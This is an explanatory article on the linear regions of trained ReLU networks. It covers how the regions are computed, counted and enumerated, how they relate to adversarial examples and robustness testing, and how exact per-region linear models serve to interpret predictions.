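# Linear regions of trained ReLU networks: their use in interpretation and their relation to adversarial robustness

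## What are the linear regions of a ReLU network?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network as a whole is also a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Unlike a network with smooth activation functions, a ReLU network divides its input space into pieces with flat sides and is an affine function on each piece, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These pieces are the network's linear regions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes them as an irregular tiling of the input space by convex polytopes, with one affine function per tile and no jumps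 in the output at the boundaries between tiles.

Early research focused on how many linear regions a network could have. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) treated this number as a measure of a model's flexibility. Later researchers have studied particular trained networks to learn what the region around an input reveals about the prediction, and whether the regions are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount to make a network misclassify them.

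### Neurons, layers and activation patterns

A network processes its input in layers. Every neuron in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias to get a result z. A hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, passing max(0, z) to the next layer. It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer normally has no ReLU, so its neurons output z itself, and a classifier predicts the class with the largest output. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, so the regions do too.

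Without its ReLUs, a network would be a single affine function, however many layers it had (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). Its nonlinearity comes entirely from neurons switching on and off. The activation pattern of an input is the list of those states, one binary digit per hidden neuron, and an activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns, and usually far fewer.

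### From a pattern to an affine function

Take a network with two hidden layers,

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the matrix Wₗ holds the weights of layer l and the vector bₗ its biases. Only the ReLUs prevent anyone from multiplying this out. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the standard way round them. Fix an input x and note which neurons are active. For each hidden layer, write down a square matrix Dₗ that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, where the entry for each neuron is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Multiplying by Dₗ keeps the values of the active neurons and sets the others to zero, which is exactly what the ReLU does at x. So

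f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and this does multiply out, to f(x) = Vx + a with

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on x only through its activation pattern, so V and a are the same for every input with that pattern. A deeper network has more factors of the same kind. Running the network once on x gives the pattern, and computing V and a then takes little extra work. The same method works, with small adjustments, for convolutional and residual networks, the usual designs for images.

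The derivation also shows that an activation region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron. A first-layer neuron's z is an affine function of x everywhere. A second-layer neuron's z is an entry of W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is affine in x as long as the first layer keeps its pattern. In both cases, the neuron stays in its current state as long as an affine expression keeps its sign. This condition is a linear inequality, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The activation region is the set of points that satisfy all these inequalities at once. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of them, so the straight segment between two points of an activation region stays inside it. Many of the inequalities may be redundant, because a neuron's hyperplane can lie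 entirely outside the region defined by the other inequalities.

### A network with four regions

Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to show all of this. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5,

and let the sign of f decide between a positive and a negative class. In matrix form W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ is (−1, 0), W₂ is (1, −2) and b₂ is 0.5.

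At the input (1, 0.8) the two neurons receive 0.8 and 0.2, so both are active and D₁ is the identity matrix. Then V = W₂W₁ = (−1, 3) and a = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which gives f = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 = 0.9. At (0.5, 0.3) the first neuron receives −0.2 and is inactive, so D₁ sets the first row of W₁ to zero. Then V = (−2, 2) and a = 0.5, which gives f = −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 = 0.1. V and a are computed the same way for the other two patterns.

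| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs in the region | f on the region | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 | positive or negative |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | positive |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 | positive or negative |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.5 | positive |

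The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedge-shaped regions. These lines are the region boundaries, where a neuron switches on or off and the slope of f changes. The decision boundary, by contrast, is the set of points where f = 0 and the predicted class changes. It follows x₁ − x₂ = 0.25 from the lower left to (0.625, 0.375), then continues at a shallower angle along −x₁ + 3x₂ = 0.5, passing through only two of the four regions.

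An input can therefore cross a region boundary without changing class. For example, moving from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.9) changes the slope of f but not the class. An input can also cross the decision boundary in the middle of a region, which changes the class but not the affine function. With more than two classes, each region splits further according to which output is largest, and Huchette and colleagues describe the set of inputs that receive a given class as a union of these polyhedral pieces.

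### Why deeper boundaries bend

In a network with one hidden layer every region boundary is a straight hyperplane, because each neuron reads the input directly. Deeper neurons read the outputs of other neurons. Suppose the small network's output feeds one more ReLU neuron, so that the new network computes

g = ReLU(−f) = ReLU(−h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5).

The new neuron switches on or off where f = 0, so the old decision boundary is now a region boundary. Its corner is still at (0.625, 0.375).

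The corner comes from the first layer, since the new neuron's boundary is a straight line in terms of h₁ and h₂, h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5 = 0. On the lower side of x₁ + x₂ = 1, h₁ is zero, so the equation depends only on x₁ − x₂. On the upper side, h₁ grows with x₁ + x₂, which tilts the line. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that for almost all choices of weights, a deeper neuron's boundary is a single hyperplane inside each region that the earlier layers create, and can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Mathematicians call these boundaries bent hyperplanes. Removing all the neurons' boundaries from the input space leaves the activation regions, which are convex because every bend lies on a wall between regions.

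### Activation regions and linear regions

Many authors use "activation region" and "linear region" as synonyms, but the two can differ. A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network is one affine function. In the network g, the bent boundary cuts two of the four original regions in half, which makes six activation regions. But g is zero wherever f is positive, and parts of all four original regions lie on that side. These four pieces form a single linear region, so g has three linear regions in all. The merged region is not convex, because (0.25, 0) and (1, 0.5) lie on its edge but their midpoint, (0.625, 0.25), has f = −0.25 and lies outside it.

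Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and they attribute the discrepancy to the same cause, a whole layer that outputs zero. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) states the agreement of the two notions as an explicit "Linear Regions Assumption" and notes that earlier papers had relied on it tacitly. In deep networks the two can differ for a non-negligible set of weights, so the common shorthand that they coincide for almost all weights is too strong. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that, outside an exceptional set of weights, two neighbouring activation regions share an affine function if and only if some entire layer is inactive along the wall between them. This can happen only with more than one hidden layer, because in a single hidden layer the neuron that switches at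 the wall has a pre-activation of exactly zero there. Small changes to the weights of g do not remove the discrepancy. Near real data, a layer with hundreds of neurons is probably seldom entirely inactive, so treating the two notions as the same does limited harm in practice.

Papers on linear regions are hard to compare because they define the term differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in the literature, no two of them equivalent, and traced minor errors in earlier work to the confusion. For instance, Huchette and colleagues define a linear region by its set of active neurons, but Hanin and Rolnick call such a region an activation region.

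### Adversarial examples and how researchers test for them

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen so that the network misclassifies it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two groups that demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers used in spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found that gradients can be used to produce such inputs efficiently, and Szegedy's group showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable to them.

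Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single input. The perturbation radius ε is the largest perturbation a test allows in the chosen norm. The usual values are 8/255 in l∞ or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in l∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes these values from the field's main leaderboard. Pixel values come in 256 brightness levels, so 8/255 means that no value may change by more than eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an l2 length of about 1.74. The l2 radius of 0.5 is therefore much stricter on perturbations spread over the whole image.

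The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the input, then moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the four-region network, f = 0.1 at the point (0.5, 0.3), and its slope there is (−2, 2). If the positive class is correct, FGSM raises x₁ and lowers x₂ to reduce f. With ε = 0.05, it reaches (0.55, 0.25), where f = −0.1, so the prediction flips. The perturbation has l∞ norm 0.05 and l2 norm about 0.07.

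FGSM is fast but gives up some attack strength, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. AutoAttack runs a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists them as two automatic PGD variants, FAB, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, used it to re-test more than fifty defended models and found that many were over ten percentage points less robust than reported.

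Adversarial training is the main empirical defence. At each step of training, an attack such as PGD looks for the perturbation within ε that hurts the current network most, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed input. In symbols, it seeks the weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The gain in robustness costs ordinary accuracy. Across 186 adversarially trained models, Bunzel found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, against ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture.

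A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack may succeed. Certified robustness means a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. That radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while a successful attack gives an upper limit. Proofs take a lot of computation for large networks, and some methods certify only part of the test inputs.

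The gap between the two kinds of evidence matters most under gradient masking, where a network appears robust because its gradients mislead or stall the attack. The four-region network gives a clear example at (0.4, 0.45), where both neurons are inactive, f is the constant 0.5 and the gradient is zero. FGSM does not move from this point, and neither does PGD if it starts there. Yet (0.56, 0.29), which is 0.16 away in l∞, has f = −0.04 and the opposite class. A method that tries nearby points without using gradients would find it.

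MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry, scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, and Bunzel counts it as the most robust model on that basis. When the attack replaces the model's own gradient with a smoother approximation, the score drops to 73.10% and the entry falls to second place. Other defences have fared much worse. NIST describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks soon broke, several of them because they only masked gradients.

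### Why one might look to the regions for an explanation

Within a single region, V and a describe the network completely. The entries of V give the effect of each input value on each score, so they can be used both to explain a prediction and to find small perturbations for an attack. Huchette and colleagues include both interpreting a network piece by piece and finding out which networks are most open to adversarial exploitation in their programme for the polyhedral view, though they add that researchers are only beginning to answer such questions. Croce and colleagues link interpretation to robustness, arguing that if very small changes to an input lead to different decisions, it is unclear what an interpretation of any one decision is worth. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the density of region boundaries around the data and offers a bound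 involving that density as a possible way towards understanding robustness.

How well a region's linear map explains the network's behavior near an input depends on whether the relevant perturbations stay inside that region. At (0.5, 0.3), the map −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 gives the score, shows that x₁ lowers it and x₂ raises it, and correctly predicts the adversarial example (0.55, 0.25), which lies in the same region. At (0.4, 0.45), the map is the constant 0.5, which gives no indication of the class change 0.16 away, because that change lies across a region boundary, where a different map applies.

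## How can the regions of a trained network be found and counted?

A network's design sets only loose limits on how many regions it has. If all the weights and biases are zero, there is a single region. But N hidden neurons allow up to 2^N activation patterns, and Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Whether a trained network's regions can be listed depends on where the network falls in this range.

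### How many regions are possible, and how many occur

A deep network can produce a very large number of linear regions by folding its input. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into another copy of t produces two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten copies use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 neurons could make at most 21.

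Such constructions are fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) destroyed much of the sawtooth in a network of this kind by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. They also proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons. As the input moves along the line, a neuron creates a boundary each time its z passes through zero. If z has a moderate slope and the bias is random, this happens only a few times per unit of length, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whichever layer it is in.

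Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions while training fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, dipped early in training and then recovered. It stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 passes over the data, while the networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images.

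In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to n inputs. If a network has N neurons and N is at least n, the expected number of activation regions in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T × N)^n / n!,

where T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights are random and have a probability density.
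- The biases also have a density, even when all the other parameters are fixed.
- The gradients of the neurons' z with respect to the input have bounded average size (and bounded higher moments).
- The density of the biases has an upper limit, so they do not bunch around particular values.

T depends on the limits in the last two assumptions. The cube must also exceed a minimum size. The network must not reuse weights, which excludes convolutional networks, but Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

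The theorem allows correlated weights, so it can in principle apply to trained networks. But nothing guarantees that the limits that T depends on stay small during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. On planes through the origin and two MNIST images, the count began near N²/2, the formula's value for n = 2 and T = 1, and changed little during training. Hanin and Rolnick then tried to increase the count by training a network with 96 neurons, which began with about 4,608 regions, to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The count rose when the network had more to memorise, but never beyond a small multiple of its starting value.

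The bound is still very large for an image classifier. For 10,000 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula with T = 1 gives roughly 10^2,900. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2^N, the number of conceivable patterns. The results make it realistic to list regions along a line, in a plane, or for a network with a handful of inputs, but not over the whole input space of an image classifier.

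### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Stargalla and colleagues showed that counting linear regions is hard even for shallow networks. With one hidden layer, a computer can quickly decide whether there is more than one region, but finding the exact number is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region that they identified. #P is a class of problems about counting solutions. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

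For a network with two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except in tiny cubes around the points that satisfy the formula. The network has a second region exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to check for a second region would also be a fast way to check whether any such formula has a solution. For networks with three or more hidden layers and n inputs, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the number of regions within a factor of 2^n, unless P = NP.

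These are worst-case results, and their proofs use networks built to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether counting is easier for networks trained by gradient descent, which seem to have fewer regions. Practical methods keep the problem manageable by examining only a line or a plane, searching a bounded part of a low-dimensional input space, or stopping before they have found every region.

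### Splitting a line segment

Restricting the input to a straight segment makes exact answers cheap. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call this operation ExactLine. Their algorithm keeps an ordered list of points on the segment, at first just its two ends, and works through the network layer by layer:

1. Compute each neuron's z at every point in the list.
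2. For each neuron, compare z at neighbouring points. If the values are a and b and have opposite signs, the neuron switches at a fraction −a/(b − a) of the way from one point to the other. Add a point there.
3. Apply the ReLU at all the points, old and new, and move on to the next layer.

The fraction is exact because no earlier neuron switches between neighbouring points, so z changes at a constant rate there.

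An example is the network g = ReLU(−h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5), with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), on the segment from (0, 0.4) to (1, 0.4). Along this segment, z runs from −0.6 to 0.4 for h₁ and from −0.4 to 0.6 for h₂. So h₁ switches at x₁ = 0.6 and h₂ at x₁ = 0.4, and the list of points, including the endpoints, is x₁ = 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. At these points, z for the last neuron is −0.5, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. Its sign changes only between 0.6 and 1, a quarter of the way along, so the algorithm adds a point at x₁ = 0.7. The segment now has four pieces.

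ExactLine splits the segment wherever the activation pattern changes, so the three pieces to the left of 0.7 are separate even though g is zero on all of them. At 0.7, f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5 also changes sign, so the same calculation gives the exact point where the segment crosses the original classifier's decision boundary.

Along a line through the input space, a layer of d neurons can cut each existing piece in at most d places, so the number of pieces is at most the product of (width + 1) over all the layers. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses this limit to judge how much of the possible count a network reaches. For a fixed number of layers, the limit is a polynomial in the width. Three layers of 32 neurons could produce up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces, but Hanin and Rolnick found counts close to the number of neurons, 96, in a network of this size trained on MNIST.

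Sotoudeh and Thakur observe that most neurons do not switch on a typical segment, and that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. It handles convolutional, max-pooling and batch-normalisation layers. They applied it to an ACAS Xu network, which advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In one head-on approach, ExactLine found a stretch of distances where the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong left" and back again. Checking a finite sample of distances had missed this stretch, and nobody knows in advance how dense a sample needs to be. Sotoudeh and Thakur also used the exact pieces to test a theory of adversarial examples and to compute integrated gradients, an explanation method, without approximation. ExactLine gives no information about inputs off the line.

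### Mapping a plane

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a polygon in a two-dimensional plane. The user often chooses a plane that passes through three images. Each first-layer neuron's hyperplane cuts the plane in a straight line. SplineCam computes where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges, connects neighbouring crossings along each line, and finds the loops in the resulting graph that each enclose a single cell. The boundaries of second-layer neurons are straight inside each cell, so SplineCam can repeat the procedure there, layer after layer. In a two-class network, treating the output neuron in the same way gives the decision boundary.

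Hanin and Rolnick used a simpler procedure for their own counts. They kept a list of polygons and added one neuron at a time, checking the sign of its z at each polygon's corners. If z has the same sign at every corner, the neuron does not cut the polygon. If the signs differ, the neuron splits the polygon in two.

A set of n straight lines divides a plane into at most on the order of n² cells. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions for a randomly initialised layer of 1,000 neurons with about 8,000 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. Humayun and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling in their VGG networks for simplicity, so the VGG16 regions are those of a modified network.

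On the same slice through MNIST, they found 318 regions in a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters and 8,814 in a convolutional network with 39,780. Convolution applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so a convolutional network has many more neurons, and so more possible boundaries, for the same number of parameters. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the number of regions. The number of corners per region hardly varied, averaging four in both kinds of network.

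### Moving from region to neighbouring region

The average of four reflects a general property of these partitions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the width and depth. A plane slice through a network is itself a ReLU network with two inputs, so its average is at most four, and large networks come close to this limit. Four-sided cells are therefore not evidence of anything the network has learned.

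To list all the regions, Gaines and Bi start from any input and write down the N inequalities that define its activation region, many of them redundant. For each inequality, they solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) to test whether loosening it would enlarge the region. If it would, the inequality forms part of the region's boundary, and flipping the corresponding neuron's state gives the activation pattern of the region on the other side. They add each new pattern to a queue and repeat the process until the queue is empty. Each region requires N linear programs, so the total computation depends mainly on the number of regions.

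Any two regions of a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons are fewer than (m + 1)^ℓ steps apart, however many inputs the network has. This is because a straight segment from one region to the other has at most (m + 1)^ℓ pieces, by the same argument as for ExactLine. For four layers of 16 neurons, the limit is 83,521, but Gaines and Bi estimated the longest distance at about 76 steps with four inputs and 71 with five.

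Their counts also allow a test of Hanin and Rolnick's claim about depth in a whole input space. A single hidden layer of N neurons with hyperplanes in general position always has

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons. For the network with two neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If depth matters little, a deep network should have about as many regions as a single layer with the same total number of neurons. The table compares that number with the average counts that Gaines and Bi found in networks trained to separate three clusters of random points.

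| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Counted, 4 inputs | Single-layer formula, 4 inputs | Counted, 5 inputs | Single-layer formula, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

Five of the six averages are within about 11% of the formula's value, and the sixth is well below it. The networks are tiny by modern standards, but the agreement is good evidence that training does not produce the exponential growth in the number of regions that depth allows.

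Rounding errors can cause even exact searches to miss regions. For one layer of 16 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 6,885 regions, while Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87, so a few of their searches probably missed a region. Gaines and Bi loosen the inequalities slightly to reduce such errors.

Regions that contain training data differ from typical regions. Gaines and Bi found that, in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and California house prices, these regions tend to have more than 2d neighbours, and they do not yet know why. For the two image datasets, they studied only the last layers, whose input was a hidden representation of 5 or 10 numbers. For CIFAR-10 and the house prices, they stopped the search after 8 million regions, then added any missed regions that contained sampled data points.

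Recent methods make these searches faster and extend them to more network architectures. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, search a tree of patterns instead of trying all 2^N, and handle networks in which a layer also receives the outputs of much earlier layers. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, search a bounded part of the input space and consider only the neurons whose boundaries cross it. Their method handles convolutional, pooling and residual layers.

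*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists regions to prove that control systems are stable. Because later layers only subdivide the regions that earlier layers have made, Hyperlyve treats each of those regions as a separate job, so many processor cores can work at once without comparing lists. On a 64-core machine, it listed the 6,370,164 regions of a control network with 8 inputs and 512 hidden neurons in 940 seconds. Two other tools had not finished after an hour. For an ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs and 39,835 regions, Hyperlyve took 8 seconds, while the other tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. On the three networks with the fewest regions, one of the other tools was faster by less than two seconds.

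More inputs soon cancel out these gains. With p inputs and m hyperplanes, the step that finds a region's walls can take time on the order of m^(p/2). Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as p grows. Their largest enumeration benchmarks have only 8 inputs.

### Counting the patterns in a dataset

Even for an image classifier, the regions that known inputs fall into are easy to find. A program records each input's activation pattern and counts the distinct patterns. This takes one pass through the network per input, so it works for networks of any size.

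The count cannot exceed the number of inputs tested. If 50,000 images produce 50,000 patterns, no two of them share an activation region, but the network could have a hundred thousand regions or 10^500. The count also doesn't show how large the regions are or which ones touch. Adding random inputs helps little in high dimensions. Wei and colleagues warn that sampling can systematically miss small regions, especially near decision boundaries, and cite earlier work showing that uniform sampling becomes exponentially less efficient at finding small regions as the input dimension grows.

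The number of neurons whose states differ between two patterns gives a rough distance between their regions. Gaines and Bi point out that this number can be too low, because a path between the regions may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once. Measures of local complexity estimate how densely boundaries pass near the data instead of counting regions.

### How a slice can mislead

ExactLine and SplineCam give exact results for their slices, but a slice intersects only a tiny share of the regions. For example, take a single hidden layer of 192 neurons whose input is the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the neurons' hyperplanes are in general position, every activation pattern occurs because there are fewer neurons than inputs, so the layer has 2^192 (about 6 × 10^57) regions. A plane through the input space intersects at most 18,529 of them, and a line at most 193.

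Regions also look larger in a slice than they are. The shortest path from an input to a neuron's boundary is at right angles to the boundary, and a random plane almost never contains that direction. In n dimensions, a boundary is typically about √(n/2) times as far away within a random plane as in the full space. For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 39, and along a random line it is about 55. An input that appears to be in the middle of a large region may therefore be very close to a boundary, and an attacker can use the short direction to cross it. Consistent with this, Humayun and colleagues found that fewer boundaries crossed a square slice of fixed size when they increased the number of input dimensions.

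Choosing the slice by hand creates other problems. A plane through three photographs consists of weighted mixtures of them, most of which don't resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Hanin and Rolnick drew their MNIST lines through the origin, and all the boundaries pass near the origin at the start of training because the biases start close to zero. Two patches of one class can also look separate in a plane when they are connected outside it.

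Humayun and colleagues found that region statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices around the same point, and suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise that part of the input space. Their result supports using slices of equal size to compare networks, or to compare different parts of one network's input space. But comparing random slices would not reveal an error they all share, and each slice is equally unlikely to contain the direction of the nearest boundary.

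## What does the region an input falls in explain about a prediction?

Explaining a single prediction requires only the coefficients V and constant a of the region that contains the input, not a list of all the regions. Within that region the network is an ordinary linear model, and statisticians have long interpreted such models by their coefficients.

The four-region network has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5. At (0.5, 0.3), where f = −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5, the output of 0.1 is the sum of −1 from x₁, 0.6 from x₂ and 0.5 from the constant. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, call a feature's coefficient its effect, which is the change in the output per unit change in the feature. They call the coefficient times the feature's value its contribution to the output.

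### Coefficients plus the region where they hold

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, built a method called OpenBox on this idea. OpenBox finds the activation pattern of each training input. Whenever a pattern is new, it stores the region's linear classifier and the inequalities that bound the region. The computation grows in proportion to the number of training inputs and the number of values in each. If a later input has a new pattern, OpenBox can add its region.

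The coefficients for a class, which form a row of V, are the gradient of that class's score with respect to the input. Simonyan and colleagues had already drawn such gradients as "saliency maps" of images in 2013. OpenBox adds the exact region in which the gradient stays constant. Chu and colleagues remove the redundant inequalities that bound the region and interpret the coefficients of the rest in the same way. An explanation then consists of the conditions that put the input in its region and the linear rule that applies there. For (0.5, 0.3), the conditions are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂.

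With several classes, the coefficients for one class mean little by themselves. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the coefficient of x₁ for every class would change every class's explanation but none of the probabilities. The difference between two classes' coefficients would stay the same, and it shows which features favour one class over the other.

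### How far approximate explanations miss

Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, treat the network as a black box. LIME changes the input at random many times, records the network's predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. They used two networks with only 10 hidden neurons each, one to separate ankle boots from bags and the other to separate coats from pullovers. LIME was too slow to process the whole test set in a day, so they used 600 images per task. OpenBox reproduced every prediction, which its method guarantees. LIME's linear models came fairly close to the network's predictions on boots and bags but were far off on coats and pullovers,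 and some of the probabilities they predicted fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

Chu and colleagues also wanted similar inputs to have similar explanations, so they compared the coefficients for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave identical coefficients for about half of the pairs, because both images lay in the same region. In the other half, the two images had different linear rules, even though these networks had only 78 and 23 activation patterns on the training data. LIME's explanations were less similar than OpenBox's throughout.

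An exact explanation can also be hard to read. On coats and pullovers, the coefficients formed a cluttered image. Chu and colleagues then trained a version with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its coefficients clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% without the constraints. However, this version was easy to read largely because it was close to a single linear classifier, with 7,874 of its 8,000 training images in one region.

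The same caution applies to another test by Chu and colleagues, in which they set an image's most heavily weighted pixels to zero. Predictions changed more when OpenBox chose the pixels than when LIME did. But they ran this test on the constrained networks, where most images share one linear rule, which unusually favours an explanation that is valid only within a region.

Monke and colleagues report much larger gaps between exact contributions and those from LIME, SHAP and a related method, BreakDown, on small networks. Relative to the typical size of the values, the differences ranged from 153% to 549% on regression tasks and from about 1,700% to 10,400% on classification. These figures overstate the errors of the approximate methods, because the exact and approximate methods measure contributions from different starting points. SHAP starts from the average prediction, while the exact method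 starts from the region's constant. On a network trained to compute |x|, SHAP's values agreed with the exact ones after a correction for this offset. Monke and colleagues left the offsets in, arguing that they are part of each explanation.

They also ranked the features by importance over whole datasets. The exact method broadly agreed with two approximate methods on five of eight datasets, but showed little agreement or opposite rankings on the other three. Their exact ranking gives every region equal weight, whether it contains one input or hundreds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) averages over inputs instead. On five datasets, its exact rankings correlated with SHAP's at 0.75 to 1.00 and with LIME's at 0.48 to 1.00. The networks and most of the datasets differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests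 that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarise the regions.

### Describing the whole network

Sudjianto and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping the Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, use the local linear models to check a network as well as to explain it. For each region, they list how many training inputs it contains and how well its linear model predicts. They also plot the models' coefficients together, so an analyst can find a feature whose effect changes sign from region to region. In a model of credit risk, such a change might be a reason to investigate. They simplify a network by merging regions and replacing the regions' linear models with fewer ones.

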